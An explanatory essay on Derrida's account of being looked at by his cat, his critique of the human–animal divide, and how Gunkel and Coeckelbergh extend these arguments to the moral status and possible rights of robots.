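# Derrida's Cat and the Moral Status of Robots

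## What happened when the cat looked at Derrida?

Jacques Derrida (1930–2004) was an Algerian-born French philosopher best known for deconstruction, a way of reading texts to find where they rely on oppositions they cannot sustain. In July 1997, at a conference on his work at Cerisy-la-Salle in Normandy, he gave an address of about ten hours on how philosophers write about animals. Near the start, he described standing naked while his cat looked at him. Scholars of human-animal relations have discussed the scene ever since. Philosophers of technology, among them David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, later drew on the surrounding argument to ask whether a robot could have moral status.

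A being has moral status, or moral standing, if it counts morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. Someone who smashes a vase may wrong its owner but not the vase. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and others can hold it responsible. A moral patient is a being to which others can owe something, whether or not it is also an agent. Most adults are both, but a newborn is only a patient. Philosophers have usually decided who counts as a patient by looking for some feature, such as reason or the capacity to suffer. Derrida instead starts with an animal that is already looking at him, before he has decided anything about it.

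The conference was the third at Cerisy on Derrida's work, and he had proposed its title, "The Autobiographical Animal". The first part of the address came out in French in 1999 and in David Wills's English translation in 2002. A book with the later sessions, on Descartes, Kant, Heidegger, Lacan and Levinas, followed in 2006, after his death, and in English in 2008.

The French title, *L'animal que donc je suis*, plays on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". *Je suis* means both "I am" and "I follow", so the title also means "the animal that therefore I follow". *When Species Kiss*, an essay in the journal *Humanimalia*, reads the pun as unsettling the thinking subject's claim to come first, since someone who follows must have somebody ahead of him.

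### The scene in the bathroom

In *The Animal That Therefore I Am (More to Follow)*, Derrida (2002) describes something he says happens every morning, though he tells it out of order and describes his shame about ten pages before he mentions the cat's breakfast. The cat follows him into the bathroom when he wakes up, because she wants to eat. When she sees him naked and in no hurry to feed her, she wants to leave. He is embarrassed to be naked in front of her, then ashamed of being embarrassed, and he wants to put something on or run out of the room. The shame is worse when another person is present, because then he no longer knows whose eyes are causing it.

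The second shame depends on a view that Derrida describes at length but does not endorse. On this view, animals go without clothes but have no idea of nakedness, so they are not really naked. Only a creature that can feel shame can be naked, and clothing joins speech, reason, laughter and burial on the list of things that humans reserve for themselves. If this is right, the cat cannot notice anything improper, and a man who covers himself in front of her is making a mistake. Derrida reaches for his clothes anyway. He calls the shame "unjustifiable" because he is treating the cat as a witness, which she cannot be under the doctrine he has inherited.

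Derrida's shame is evidence about him more than about the cat, since people can feel watched by a portrait. He needs something more to show that a real onlooker was there, and he never argues for it. He takes it as certain that the cat sees him, which is a reasonable assumption about a cat.

### Why it has to be a real cat

Derrida insists that he means "a real cat, truly, believe me, a little cat", and denies that she is any of the cats of Montaigne, Baudelaire, Rilke, Buber or Lewis Carroll. He says she does not respond to him as a specimen of her species. Before he has identified her as male or female, he sees "this irreplaceable living being" that has walked into his space. She is also mortal. Her name will outlast her, and each time one of them leaves the room, the parting foreshadows his death as well as hers.

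If the cat stood for cats in general, Derrida would be facing an idea he already had, and he could classify it and carry on. This is harder to do with a particular animal that he has not yet classified. He calls such a being "wholly other", meaning that he cannot reduce it to a version of himself or to an example of a kind. His insistence that the cat is a particular one also prepares for his later attack on "the Animal", the single category into which, he says, philosophers put every living thing that is not human.

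Derrida himself raises some doubt about how free of symbolism the cat is. He points out that "it really was a kitten, after all" is a line from *Through the Looking-Glass*, so his protest that she is a real cat might itself be a quotation. Chrulew (2006), in *Feline Divinanimality*, connects the scene with Derrida's reading of Genesis and sees the cat in God's place, looking at the naked man. Wills, in a translator's note, reads the scene as a new version of the myth, in which an animal makes man aware that he is naked rather than bringing about his fall. The main argument does not require the cat to be free of symbolism, only that somebody other than Derrida was in the room and could see him.

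### What philosophers left out

Derrida then says that most writing about animals comes from people who have observed them and reflected on them, but who write as if no animal had ever looked back. He names Descartes, Kant, Heidegger, Lacan and Levinas, and says they treat the animal as a "theorem". *Without Asking* (Cervato, 2024) explains that the word comes from the Greek verb for looking, with an ending that makes it passive, so a theorem is literally a thing looked at.

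Derrida assumes that animals had looked at these men, and he accuses them of leaving the experience out of their theories. He calls the omission a disavowal, meaning that they denied the experience as much as they misunderstood it. He thinks including it would have changed a good deal, because an animal that looks at a man has a point of view on him that he did not create and cannot access. Descartes took up the question "who am I?" by setting aside whatever he could doubt and examining his own thinking. Derrida asks the question in front of the cat: "Whom should this be asked of if not of the other?" He adds that it should perhaps be asked of the cat itself, though he does not expect an answer in words. His point is that philosophers defined the human on their own, by comparison with animals, and gave no weight to the fact that the animals could see them.

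Derrida's claim is too sweeping as history. He says that the habit "probably" unites all philosophers, at least from Descartes on, but one of his own footnotes quotes Martin Buber, a twentieth-century philosopher, on looking into a cat's eyes and finding there the question "Do I really exist?" Buber took account of being looked at in a work of philosophy. The charge may still hold for the five philosophers Derrida goes on to read closely.

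A more serious problem is that a cat's seeing a man does not show that he owes her anything. Derrida links the two partly through a French idiom. As Wills explains in another note, *l'animal nous regarde* means both "the animal looks at us" and "the animal is our concern". A pun can suggest that looking and owing belong together, but it can't show that they do. For an argument, Derrida's readers have to go to Emmanuel Levinas.

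### Levinas's face, the snake and the dog

Levinas (1906–1995), a Lithuanian-born French philosopher, held that ethics comes before knowledge. He used the term "the face" for the way another being makes a demand on me before I know what it is, not for its physical features. In a passage from *Ethics and Infinity*, reproduced in the online selection *Levinas Quotations*, he contrasts the face with the kind of information found in a passport. Calling someone a professor at the Sorbonne places that person in relation to other things, whereas the face has meaning by itself. Levinas also said that the best way to meet someone is not even to notice the colour of his eyes.

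In Levinas's later work, as Cervato describes it, people undergo responsibility before they have chosen or even understood anything. Derrida describes the bathroom scene in much the same vocabulary. He calls nudity "passivity" and says the cat has seen him before he sees himself seen. In effect, he takes Levinas's account of meeting another person and replaces that person with a cat.

Levinas himself was reluctant to do that. In the summer of 1986, Ainley, Hughes and Wright, graduate students at the University of Warwick, interviewed him at his home in Paris. The original French recording later resurfaced, and Atterton and Wright drew on it for *Face-to-face with animals* (2019), a volume on Levinas and animals. In the version that Cervato quotes, Levinas grants that "one cannot entirely refuse the dog a face". But he says that we learn what a face is from other humans and only afterwards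 find it in animals, and that he does not know whether a snake has one.

Levinas doubted whether a snake has a face because, as he understood Darwin, living things struggle only to stay alive. He thought humans were new in being able to put another's life above their own, and he called this idea his entire philosophy. But his argument confuses moral agents with moral patients, the beings to whom something can be owed. If true, it shows that snakes are not moral agents, but they could still be moral patients. A newborn does not put other lives above its own either, and we can still owe it something. Levinas did think that human responsibility extends to animals, but he modelled the extension on what humans owe one another.

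The other animal in the dispute is a dog called Bobby. Levinas spent most of the Second World War as a prisoner of war in Germany, in a labour unit for Jewish soldiers. In a short 1975 essay, "The Name of a Dog, or Natural Rights", he recalls that the people who passed the prisoners looked at them as less than human. For a few weeks a stray dog attached himself to the group and barked with delight when they came back from work. Levinas writes that the dog had no doubt they were men. He calls Bobby the last Kantian in Nazi Germany, but adds that the dog lacked the brain to turn his maxims into universal laws.

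So Levinas had been in something like Derrida's position, in far worse circumstances, and had written about it. This counts against the claim that he wrote as if no animal had ever looked at him. The charge of disavowal fits better, because Levinas credits the dog with a recognition that the human onlookers withheld, then almost immediately denies that the dog is entitled to be called moral.

Derrida's main complaint is that Levinas is inconsistent. Levinas bases responsibility on the otherness of the other and rejects likeness as its basis. Derrida therefore asks, in a passage that Cervato quotes, "isn't the animal more other still" than the person in whom I recognise my brother? An ethics of the other should put the animal's claim first, but Levinas puts it second, by analogy with the human claim. This is a strong criticism from inside Levinas's system, because he cannot say that obligation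 doesn't depend on resemblance and then include animals to the extent that they resemble people.

A defender of Levinas has one good reply, which is that he never meant otherness as a quantity that gives the strangest creature the greatest claim. Cervato thinks Derrida's criticism is correct but incomplete, because it does not clearly show why Levinas's subject is deaf to animals. Her explanation begins from language. For Levinas, a face shows itself by expressing itself, as a speaker does, and not by being visible. On that account the snake lacks speech, and no amount of strangeness makes up for it. The dispute then shifts to whether only a speaker can address anyone, and so to the contrast between responding and merely reacting, which Derrida challenges elsewhere in the lecture. Gunkel later put Derrida's question to Levinas again, this time about machines instead of animals.

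### Haraway's objection

The best-known complaint about the scene comes from Donna Haraway, an American scholar of science and technology who has written at length about living with dogs. In *When Species Meet*, Haraway (2008) credits Derrida with knowing that he was in the presence of someone and with refusing to speak for the cat. But she objects that he then lost interest in the cat because "shame trumped curiosity." He never asked what the cat was doing or feeling that morning, or what she might have been inviting him to do. Haraway says his nakedness meant nothing to the cat, except that it kept him from greeting her properly.

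Haraway thinks the loss is philosophical as well as personal. With nothing more to learn from the cat, Derrida fell back on Jeremy Bentham's question of whether animals can suffer, which leads to pity. She does not dismiss pity, but she would rather ask whether animals can play or work, and whether a philosopher could learn to play with this cat.

Haraway uses the work of Barbara Smuts to show that one can look back at an animal and learn by doing so. Smuts studied baboons in Kenya for her doctorate. She had been trained to behave like a rock until the animals stopped noticing her, but they kept looking at her, and the more she ignored their looks, the less satisfied they seemed. So she changed how she walked, sat, and used her eyes and voice, copying the signals the baboons gave one another. After that, when she came too close, they no longer simply fled. They gave her what she calls "very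 deliberate dirty looks", and she moved off. Smuts took this to mean that they now treated her as someone they could communicate with. In Haraway's retelling, the baboons grant the human a face.

Derrida has some defence. He describes the cat's gaze as "uninterpretable", and a philosopher who studied feline body language might learn about cats in general but lose sight of this one. He was also somewhat more curious than Haraway makes out. He reports that the cat wants breakfast and then the door opened, and he quotes Montaigne wondering whether he is a pastime to his cat more than she is to him, which is close to the question about play that Haraway wishes Derrida had asked.

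But the cat's singularity is only a partial defence. If this cat is irreplaceable, then what she wanted on a given morning is part of what makes her so, and finding out need not turn her into a specimen. Smuts, for example, learned baboon manners from particular baboons who were looking at her. Derrida also cannot easily dismiss the science, since in the later sessions he faults philosophers for ignoring what researchers had found about animal behaviour. Haraway notes that he does not explicitly consider such scientists when he sorts writers into those who have met an animal's gaze and those who have not.

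Her objection doesn't affect Derrida's central inference, because the cat had a point of view on him whether or not he asked about it. But it does show how little of the scene concerns the cat. Apart from the breakfast and the door, nearly everything Derrida records about being looked at is its effect on him.

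## Why does Derrida reject a single line between humans and animals, and where does he put machines?

Levinas's hesitation over the snake belongs to a long tradition. According to Derrida, philosophers from Aristotle to Lacan say that the animal has no language or, more exactly, that it cannot respond. For them, to respond is to answer someone freely, whereas a stimulus or a program triggers a reaction. On this view, a dog that runs to the door when the bell rings is reacting, and only its owner can respond to the person outside.

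Derrida rejects a single line between humans and animals for two reasons. He thinks nothing in the world matches the phrase "the Animal", and he doubts that even humans respond without some reaction mixed in. The second reason brings machines into his argument, because Descartes and Lacan both use machines as examples of what does not count as a response.

### One word for the lizard and the dog

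Derrida points out that the singular word "animal" covers creatures as different as the lizard and the dog, the protozoon and the dolphin, the ant and the silkworm. The word groups them only because none of them is human. He is criticizing this category, not the zoological one, which includes humans and no longer includes protozoa.

Derrida calls the habit of speaking of "the animal" in the singular a *bêtise*, a stupid mistake, from *bête*, "beast". He also calls it a crime against animals, and he asks whether the commandment "Thou shalt not kill" concerns only human victims. He says he may be mistaken, but he has never seen a great philosopher, from Plato to Heidegger, object to the habit in principle.

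Derrida rejects the idea that humans are simply one more animal, saying he has "never believed in some homogeneous continuity" between the two. He thinks anyone who overlooked the gap would be ignoring a great deal of evidence. He also distrusts attempts to reduce the matter to biology, whose "sinister connotations" he assumes his audience knows. He presumably has racial science and eugenics in mind. He aims to thicken the limit between humans and animals and multiply its forms, which he compares to curdling milk.

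Derrida proposes three theses about the gap between humans and animals. First, it does not have two edges, with Man on one and the Animal in general on the other. Second, it has a history, which is still going on. Third, beyond the human edge there is a "heterogeneous multiplicity of the living" rather than a single opposing side.

Derrida's thesis that the boundary between humans and animals has more than one edge changes what an investigator looks for. With a single line, one difference decides everything, and a being without speech is classed with oysters. With several lines in different places, an elephant may be close to us in mourning and far from us in grammar, and neither fact determines the other.

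Derrida uses "history" partly to mean the last two centuries, in which industrial farming, mass artificial insemination and genetic manipulation have changed both what animals are and how people treat them. But only humans tell this history, so the account of how the border between humans and animals arose comes from one side of it.

In the thesis about multiplicity, Derrida corrects the phrase "the living" almost immediately, because to use it is to say "too much or not enough". He speaks instead of relations between the living and the dead, across realms that are increasingly hard to sort into organic and inorganic. These relations could include machines, though he does not mention them at this point.

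Derrida invented the word *animot* to remind his listeners that there is no animal in general, only many different animals. It sounds like *animaux*, the plural of *animal*, but he gives it a singular article, *l'animot*, which Wills notes is jarring in spoken French. He asks the audience to substitute it silently whenever he says "animal". The ending, *mot*, means "word", and humans have mostly relied on having words to set themselves apart. Derrida doesn't propose "giving speech back" to animals, but would rather think of the absence of words as something other than a lack.

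A researcher who teaches a chimpanzee to sign, and argues from its success that chimpanzees deserve better treatment, has accepted language as the measure of how animals should be treated. If lacking words is not a defect, a chimpanzee doesn't need to sign to deserve better treatment. But *animot* is still one noun for a great many creatures, a problem Derrida partly admits when he pictures his own collection of animots as a circus in which a trainer makes his sad subjects file past.

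The three theses also leave open which of the many possible differences bear on how we should treat a being. A farmer could accept that pigs and hens differ in countless ways and still ask what he owes to either. Derrida comes closest to an answer when he discusses suffering.

### "Can they suffer?"

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Derrida thinks this question differs in kind from the older ones, though most philosophers take Bentham to be replacing one qualifying feature with another. The older questions were about powers, such as speaking, reasoning, burying one's dead or inventing a technique. Suffering, Derrida says, is a "not-being-able", and he rewrites Bentham's question as "can they not be able?" On this reading, he shares a weakness with an animal, since both are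 vulnerable and will die.

Derrida also appeals to a different kind of certainty from Descartes, who looked for what he could not doubt. Derrida says the suffering and panic people witness in certain animals are "undeniable", and that this comes before any question of doubt or proof. People who hear a dog scream don't first establish that it feels pain and then decide to pity it. But people can repress their pity, and Derrida describes the past two centuries as a war over it between those who violate animal life and the few, "minority, weak, marginal", who protest.

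Being able to suffer is still a capacity in the ordinary sense, and a stone lacks it because of what a stone is. Derrida is right that a creature undergoes pain rather than exercising it like a skill, but only some things can undergo pain, and Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?", separates them from the rest. Derrida's reading of that question therefore does not fully escape the properties approach, which looks for a feature that qualifies a being for moral status. It mostly changes how we come to know about the feature, through being moved rather than by inference.

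This way of knowing has limits too. Derrida says "certain animals", and people seriously disagree about oysters and have disagreed about dogs. He claims that even Descartes could not say that animals were insensitive to suffering, but he later examines a letter in which Descartes imagines a careful man concluding almost exactly that.

### The man who built automata

Derrida discusses the letter of March 1638 in the book's second chapter. He says he added the *donc* ("therefore") to his title late, and Thomson (2017) points out in *Jeu d'écarts* that Derrida added it to summon Descartes to court.

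According to Descartes, we all have a prejudice that animals have feelings like ours, because since childhood we have watched them behave rather as we do. To get rid of this prejudice, he imagines a man who has grown up without ever seeing an animal. The man is good at mechanics and builds automata in the shape of a man, a horse, a dog and a bird. They walk, eat and breathe, cry out when someone strikes them, and run away from loud noises. He cannot always tell the artificial men from real ones.

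He learns two tests from experience, which Descartes had set out the year before in the *Discourse on the Method*. Automata never answer a question, by word or by sign, except by chance. They also do some things more reliably than the wisest person but fail at others worse than the greatest fool. Then the man sees real animals for the first time. They fail both tests, so he judges that they have no real feeling or passion like ours. He takes them for automata made by nature, and therefore far better than his own.

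Derrida's main objection is that the verdict depends on whether an animal answers or merely makes a noise that happens to fit, and Descartes does not explain the difference. Earlier in the address, Derrida makes a similar point about the end of *Through the Looking-Glass*. Alice complains that she can't have a conversation with a kitten that purrs whatever she says to it. She could manage if it purred for yes and mewed for no. Derrida calls this "very Cartesian" and finds it odd that she assumes one can always tell a yes from a no with a human being. Montaigne, writing before Descartes, thought that we speak to our dogs and they answer us.

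Language models now answer open questions on almost any subject. Descartes thought, in the *Discourse*, that no machine could do this. Anyone who still says these models only react would have to explain what makes a response more than an apt reply, and Derrida finds that explanation missing.

The order in which the man in the letter meets things also suits Descartes's argument, since he spends years among mechanical dogs before he sees a real one. Thomson reads Derrida as showing that Descartes appeals to what the man perceives and understands, when the judgement has already settled what he can perceive and understand. Descartes could answer that ordinary people are no better off, since they knew dogs before they knew machines, and that he tells the story to offset this. That is a fair answer, but the man raised among machines judges dogs by machines, and Descartes gives no reason to trust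 him more than a man raised among dogs.

Derrida also objects that the man looks at the animals, compares them with his automata and decides what they are, but no animal ever looks at him as the cat looked at Derrida in the bathroom.

Thomson thinks Derrida is himself guilty of prejudging, because he examines Descartes only halfway through the book, after dismissing him several times. Thomson also finds a more interesting Descartes in Derrida's own account, one who declined, in the second *Meditation*, to define himself as a man or even as a rational animal. These objections count against Derrida's handling of Descartes in general, but the weakness in Descartes's letter remains, since one can see it without accepting anything else Derrida says about him.

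### Lacan's computer

Three centuries later, the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan (1901–1981) drew the line in nearly the same place. Derrida discusses him in the book's third chapter, "And Say the Animal Responded?" Lacan accepted that animals signal to one another and that a hunted animal can feint by setting off in the wrong direction. But he denied that an animal could pretend to pretend or erase its own tracks. He also held that no computer could turn a reaction into a response.

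Derrida accepts that reacting differs from responding, and he does not argue that the computer responds. But he doubts that the two can be fully separated, even in humans. A person who answers a question uses words that others have used before and follows habits she did not choose, so even a free and considered response is partly an automatic reaction. He thinks a psychoanalyst in particular should have seen this, because psychoanalysis traces much of what people say to an unconscious that repeats itself.

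Derrida makes a similar argument about erasing one's tracks, a power Lacan had denied to animals. Any trace can disappear for good, as Derrida says in the first part of the address, but it doesn't follow that anyone, "man or animal", can erase his own traces at will. Humans may therefore lack this power too.

We hold people responsible because we think they answer for themselves, so one worry is that everyone has an excuse if part of every answer is automatic. Derrida replies that doubt about whether one has really decided, or really taken responsibility, is part of ethics and does not destroy it. He wants to keep the difference between reaction and response, but to find it in many forms and degrees among living things instead of using it to separate humans from all other animals.

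If no human response is free of automatic reaction, then Lacan can't deny that a computer responds merely because something automatic goes on inside it. But Derrida gives no reason to think that it does respond. One can agree with him and still think that a thermostat only reacts while a friend mostly responds, and he offers no way to place anything in between.

### Between the living and the nonliving

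Derrida makes few direct remarks about machines. In the second chapter he raises the possibility of a concept of the machine different from Descartes's, and mentions artificial intelligence there. A few pages later, while discussing the letter, he notes that machines have growing powers of response. In the first part of the address, he describes a virus that invades everything he writes, and likens it to a computer virus, "Neither animal nor nonanimal, organic or inorganic, living or dead". This "quasi-animal" could delete a trace, which Lacan thought an animal could not do. Derrida asks whether it is something completely different from a species of animal, and leaves the question open.

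Derrida's most general remark is about the trace, his term for any mark that refers beyond itself, such as a footprint or a written word. In the second chapter, he says the trace concerns all living things and all relations between the living and the nonliving.

Senatore (2018), in *Leaving a Trace in the World (II)*, explains how Derrida developed this idea in a dispute with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl thought consciousness was immediately present to itself. His best example was silent inner speech, in which I seem to hear what I mean as I mean it, without relying on anything outside me. Derrida answered that a present moment can exist as such only if another moment retains it as just past. Even the most private thought therefore contains a trace of something no longer there. Senatore concludes that consciousness is an effect of the trace, and that distinctions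 such as reaction and response, or automatism and freedom, belong within a single history of life. If he is right, nobody can exclude animals or machines for lacking a pure presence to themselves, because humans lack it too.

A defender of machines will find little stronger support than this in Derrida, and other passages count against machines. He defines the animot as "an irreducible living multiplicity of mortals". The cat mattered to him partly because she would die. Discussing Bentham, he describes compassion as a "sharing of this suffering among the living", which leaves out anything that neither lives nor suffers. Even the trace is "another name for 'life'" in a passage that Senatore quotes from Derrida's earlier work.

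Nothing Derrida says about machines implies that someone could wrong one. The trace is too common to support that claim, since typewriters and landslides both leave traces. Vulnerability is a better basis for it, but Derrida describes vulnerability in terms of suffering and death. At most, his remarks imply that if something automatic goes on in us too, calling a thing a machine doesn't settle what we owe it.

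### Whether "rights" is the right word

Derrida's work is also a difficult basis for machine rights, because he was unsure that "rights" was a suitable concept even for animals. He sympathises with people who protest on animals' behalf, but says that animal rights are "still presented in such a problematic way". In the book's second chapter, he argues that the modern idea of a right depends on an idea of the subject, a free being who says "I" and answers for itself, and that philosophers arrived at this idea partly by excluding animals. If we give animals rights modelled on human ones, we are again asking how far they resemble us.

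A lawyer might reply that infants have rights, though they don't say "I" or answer for anything. People have already extended the concept of rights beyond the speaking, responsible subject it began with, and could extend it further. Derrida offers no substitute that a court could apply. He speaks of obligations "with respect to the living in general", which is broader than the language of rights but leaves open what, if anything, we owe to a machine.

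## How does Gunkel carry the argument from animals to machines?

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, thinks Derrida's criticism of "the Animal" should extend to machines. In *The Machine Question* (2012), he argues that philosophers who opened ethics to animals then excluded machines in much the same way as earlier philosophers had excluded animals. He does not try to prove that any machine has a mind.

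Gunkel (2013) gives a shorter version of the argument in *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*. The title recalls Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of the rights of women and Thomas Taylor's parody of it, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. Taylor hoped to discredit Wollstonecraft by showing that her reasoning would also cover animals. Gunkel extends the reasoning of animal ethicists to machines, and admits that this seems to destabilise what they achieved.

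The argument has seven steps:

1. Philosophers usually decide whether a being has moral status by looking for a property, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer.
2. Nobody has defined these properties well enough to settle the hard cases.
3. Nobody can check whether another being has them, because nobody has access to another's mind.
4. Choosing a property and drawing a line with it is itself a moral act, and the people who do it have already placed themselves inside the line.
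5. Since Descartes, "machine" has been the name for whatever falls outside. An ethics that admits animals and stops at machines therefore repeats the exclusion it set out to end.
6. Levinas offers a way to avoid drawing the line, because he thinks another being makes a demand on me before I know what it is.
7. Levinas kept this for humans, but his account gives him no good reason to. Without the restriction, nobody can rule out in advance that a machine might make such a demand.

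One of Gunkel's examples is Simroid, a robot that the company Kokoro made to train dentists. It cries out in pain when students hurt it. Gunkel mentions it only when he discusses suffering, but the rest of his argument can be applied to it too.

### The trouble with looking for a mind

Coeckelbergh named the usual method the properties approach. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) sets out its logic: if property P is sufficient for moral status S, and entity E has property P, then E has moral status S. For example, if feeling pain is sufficient for moral status, and Simroid feels pain, then Simroid has moral status. Most people would deny that Simroid feels pain, and Gunkel asks what they are denying and how they know.

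To examine what people say machines lack, Gunkel turns to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who once imagined trying to build a robot that feels pain. Dennett concluded that nobody could build one because an engineer would have no true theory of pain to work from. He could list the causes and effects of pain, but "pain itself does not appear" on the list. Gunkel finds the same problem with consciousness and personhood, which philosophers define in many incompatible ways.

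When Simroid cries out, a student at the dental school can judge whether it is in pain only from outward signs such as a cry or a flinch, and the same is true with a human patient. Gunkel cites Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical defender of animals, who grants that nobody can observe another's pain, whether it belongs to a best friend or a stray dog. Trying to settle the question by building a machine that really suffers would raise an ethical problem. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on machine ethics, ask whether it could be right to build one, given the pain it would feel.

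These two difficulties leave Simroid's status uncertain, but they do not show that anyone has treated it badly. To show that, Gunkel needs the claim that drawing the line is a moral act. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014), in *Facing Animals*, illustrate this claim with a story that the conservationist Aldo Leopold took from Homer. Odysseus came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave-girls on one rope. Leopold says this raised no question of right or wrong, because the girls were property. The decision that made the killing permissible came earlier, when their society classed them as things. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel use Derrida's terms to say that everything depends on who counts as a "who" and what counts as a "what".

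One way to include machines is to lower the standard for moral status until everything meets it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi comes close to this with his information ethics, in which anything that exists as a coherent body of information deserves some respect. Simroid and the drill would both qualify. Gunkel credits Floridi with including machines but rejects his method, because Floridi still picks one feature that all the members share and has the authority to pick it. Gunkel follows Levinas in thinking that this does a kind of violence to others, because it includes them only as more of the same.

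### "The very mechanism of the exclusion"

In *The Symptom of Ethics*, Gunkel (2022) points out that Descartes likened animals to automata and so excluded both from moral consideration, which philosophers have since extended to animals but not to machines. Tom Regan, a leading defender of animals, complained that G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains no hint of interest in them. Gunkel says one could now make the same complaint about the literature on animals, which has almost nothing on machines.

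Gunkel also makes the stronger claim in *The Machine Question* that the machine is "the very mechanism of the exclusion of the other", as well as one of the excluded others (quoted in Mark Coeckelbergh's 2012 review, *David J. Gunkel*). He means that philosophers exclude a being from ethics by calling it a machine. In the 2022 essay, he compares the machine to what the philosopher Slavoj Žižek calls a symptom, something that a system shuts out but needs in order to mark its own limits.

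An animal ethicist who says that a dog is no mere machine, because it can feel, has accepted that mere machines don't count morally. She would object if the dental students drilled a conscious dog's teeth, but not if they drilled Simroid's. Gunkel thinks she has extended moral concern to dogs but still excludes machines by the method Descartes used to exclude animals. Descartes was wrong about dogs, but it doesn't follow that she is wrong about Simroid. The parallel supports Gunkel's argument only if her grounds for distinguishing dogs from Simroid are as poor as he says.

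### Levinas without the restriction to humans

Gunkel is drawn to Levinas because Levinas's ethics does not require solving the problem of other minds. If the other's demand comes before I know who is making it, then ethics begins while I am still ignorant of the other's inner life. On this account, people meet someone and have to respond before they sort the world into agents, who can act, and patients, who can suffer.

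A student who jerks the drill away when Simroid cries out responds before forming any view about what Simroid is. For Gunkel, the ethical question starts with this response, whereas someone who follows the properties approach would call it a reflex and ask whether the facts justify it.

As Derrida had complained, Levinas's other is human. Gunkel proposes to follow Levinas while "agreeing with him against himself", a phrase Derrida had used about a different pair of thinkers. The philosopher Matthew Calarco had already argued that if nobody knows where the face begins and ends, "anything might take on a face". Calarco was willing to consider insects, dirt, hair, fingernails and ecosystems, but Gunkel notices that he doesn't list machines.

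Gunkel says at the start of the 2013 essay that his answer to the question of machine standing is yes, but near the end he says the question has no simple yes or no answer. Both can be true if his "yes" means only that nobody may exclude machines in advance. The book ends similarly. In a review also titled *The Machine Question*, the philosopher Colin Allen reports that Gunkel admits to having no practical advice to give and calls the questioning "irresolvable", so the dental school would not learn from Gunkel whether to keep using Simroid.

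### How much of this comes from the cat?

Gunkel makes little use of the scene in the bathroom. In *The Machine Question*, the cat comes up in a quotation from Haraway's criticism of the scene. In the book's last sentence, Gunkel asks readers to reconsider "what respond means", a phrase from the pages where Derrida discusses Alice's kitten. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, Gunkel cites Derrida's lecture on Bentham and Descartes but never mentions the cat. He takes the distinction between "who" and "what" from another of Derrida's books, *Paper Machine*.

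*Facing Animals* comes closest to Derrida's scene with the cat, but only in a single clause. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say that a particular animal's otherness shows itself in an actual encounter, when the animal "looks back at us", and they cite an early page of Derrida's lecture. They don't mention the bathroom, his nakedness or his shame.

Gunkel mainly carries over Derrida's wider critique of drawing a single line between humans and animals and of deciding who counts morally before meeting them. This makes the step to machines easier. Derrida's shame depended on a cat who could see him, but a critique of how philosophers sort beings into kinds can apply to robots even if no robot has ever seen anyone.

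### Coeckelbergh's version

Mark Coeckelbergh reached a similar position by a different argument. He proposed a social-relational justification of moral consideration for robots in a 2010 article and developed it in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012). He asks how people come to see something as mattering morally, and answers that language, social relations and technology have already shaped what they see.

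Properties still matter in this account, but only as they appear to people in a social setting. Simroid's cry affects how students treat it, whether or not it feels pain. Their treatment would also depend on whether the instructor called Simroid "the patient" or "the unit", and whether it spent the night in a chair or a cupboard.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel disagree about how much control we have over who has moral status. Gunkel writes in *The Machine Question* that "we, and we alone" are responsible for deciding whom to include. Coeckelbergh thinks this overstates our control, since moral status grows out of conditions that no individual chose. In 2023 he added that declaring that something has moral status helps to give it that status, much as a registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married. They now present the two accounts as one relational approach with different theoretical angles.

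Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's 2014 paper is about animals, but it shows most clearly how their approach works. It starts from an inconsistency. Most people who write on the subject think that an animal's moral standing should depend on its properties, yet people eat pigs and treat dogs as family for reasons that have little to do with the biology of either. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel put off telling people to be more consistent and first ask under what conditions an animal comes to count morally.

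In the authors' terms, names, living arrangements and language can give an animal a face or take it away. Farm children are often forbidden to name young animals that are going to slaughter, because it is hard to eat an animal one has named. A pet lives in the house among people, while workers on an industrial farm have almost no chance to know any particular animal. Words like "pork" help diners forget that they are eating a pig. The authors warn against treating a face as one more property to test for, because that would bring back the method they reject.

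Besides the look, the paper takes from Derrida the complaint that "the animal" is a word by which humans gave themselves authority over other creatures. It uses his word *animot* to show that words can both give a face and remove one. It also quotes his remark that the animal remains for Levinas "a machine that doesn't speak". Derrida was criticizing how Levinas treats animals, but Gunkel would also ask why being a machine should settle something's moral status.

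The paper describes how animals acquire moral standing but does not say that people should give it to more of them. It states explicitly that its analysis does not require farmers to treat every animal as they would a pet. The analysis alone would therefore not require anyone to start naming robots.

### Can robots have rights, and should they?

In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel separates two questions that people often run together. Whether robots *can* have rights depends on what robots are or might become. Whether they *should* have rights is a moral and political matter. Since David Hume, many philosophers have held that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone, so an answer to one question need not settle the other. This gives four possible positions:

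- Robots cannot have rights, so they should not. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson holds that computer systems, however independently they behave, will always be products of human decisions. Gunkel and Cripe (2014), in *Apocalypse Not*, quote her as a representative of the view that machines are tools. Simroid would be a piece of teaching equipment, and its designers would be answerable for its cries.
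- Robots can have rights, so they should. The philosopher Jeff Sebo is a recent example, since he bases moral status for AI on the capacity for sentience, or even a high enough probability of it. A Simroid with a serious chance of feeling pain would have a claim on the students.
- Robots can have rights, but they should not. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) that people should treat robots as property and avoid building any to which they would owe something. If engineers could build a Simroid that truly suffered, they would have a duty not to.
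- Robots cannot have rights, but they should. Kate Darling, who studies how people behave towards robots, has suggested legal protection for social robots, on the ground that people respond to them as if they were alive and that cruelty to them may spread. The law might then forbid someone to torment Simroid for fun, even though it feels nothing.

A "right" in this debate need not be a human right. Redaelli (2025), in *Dal volto all'interfaccia* ("From face to interface"), explains that Gunkel wants a status that would allow society to integrate robots morally and legally, where it now treats them as mere things, and that he is not proposing to let them vote. Gunkel relies on the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who divided rights into privileges, claims, powers and immunities. A being could have one of these without the others. For example, a law that let delivery robots use the pavement would give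 them a privilege without implying that they had a claim to life.

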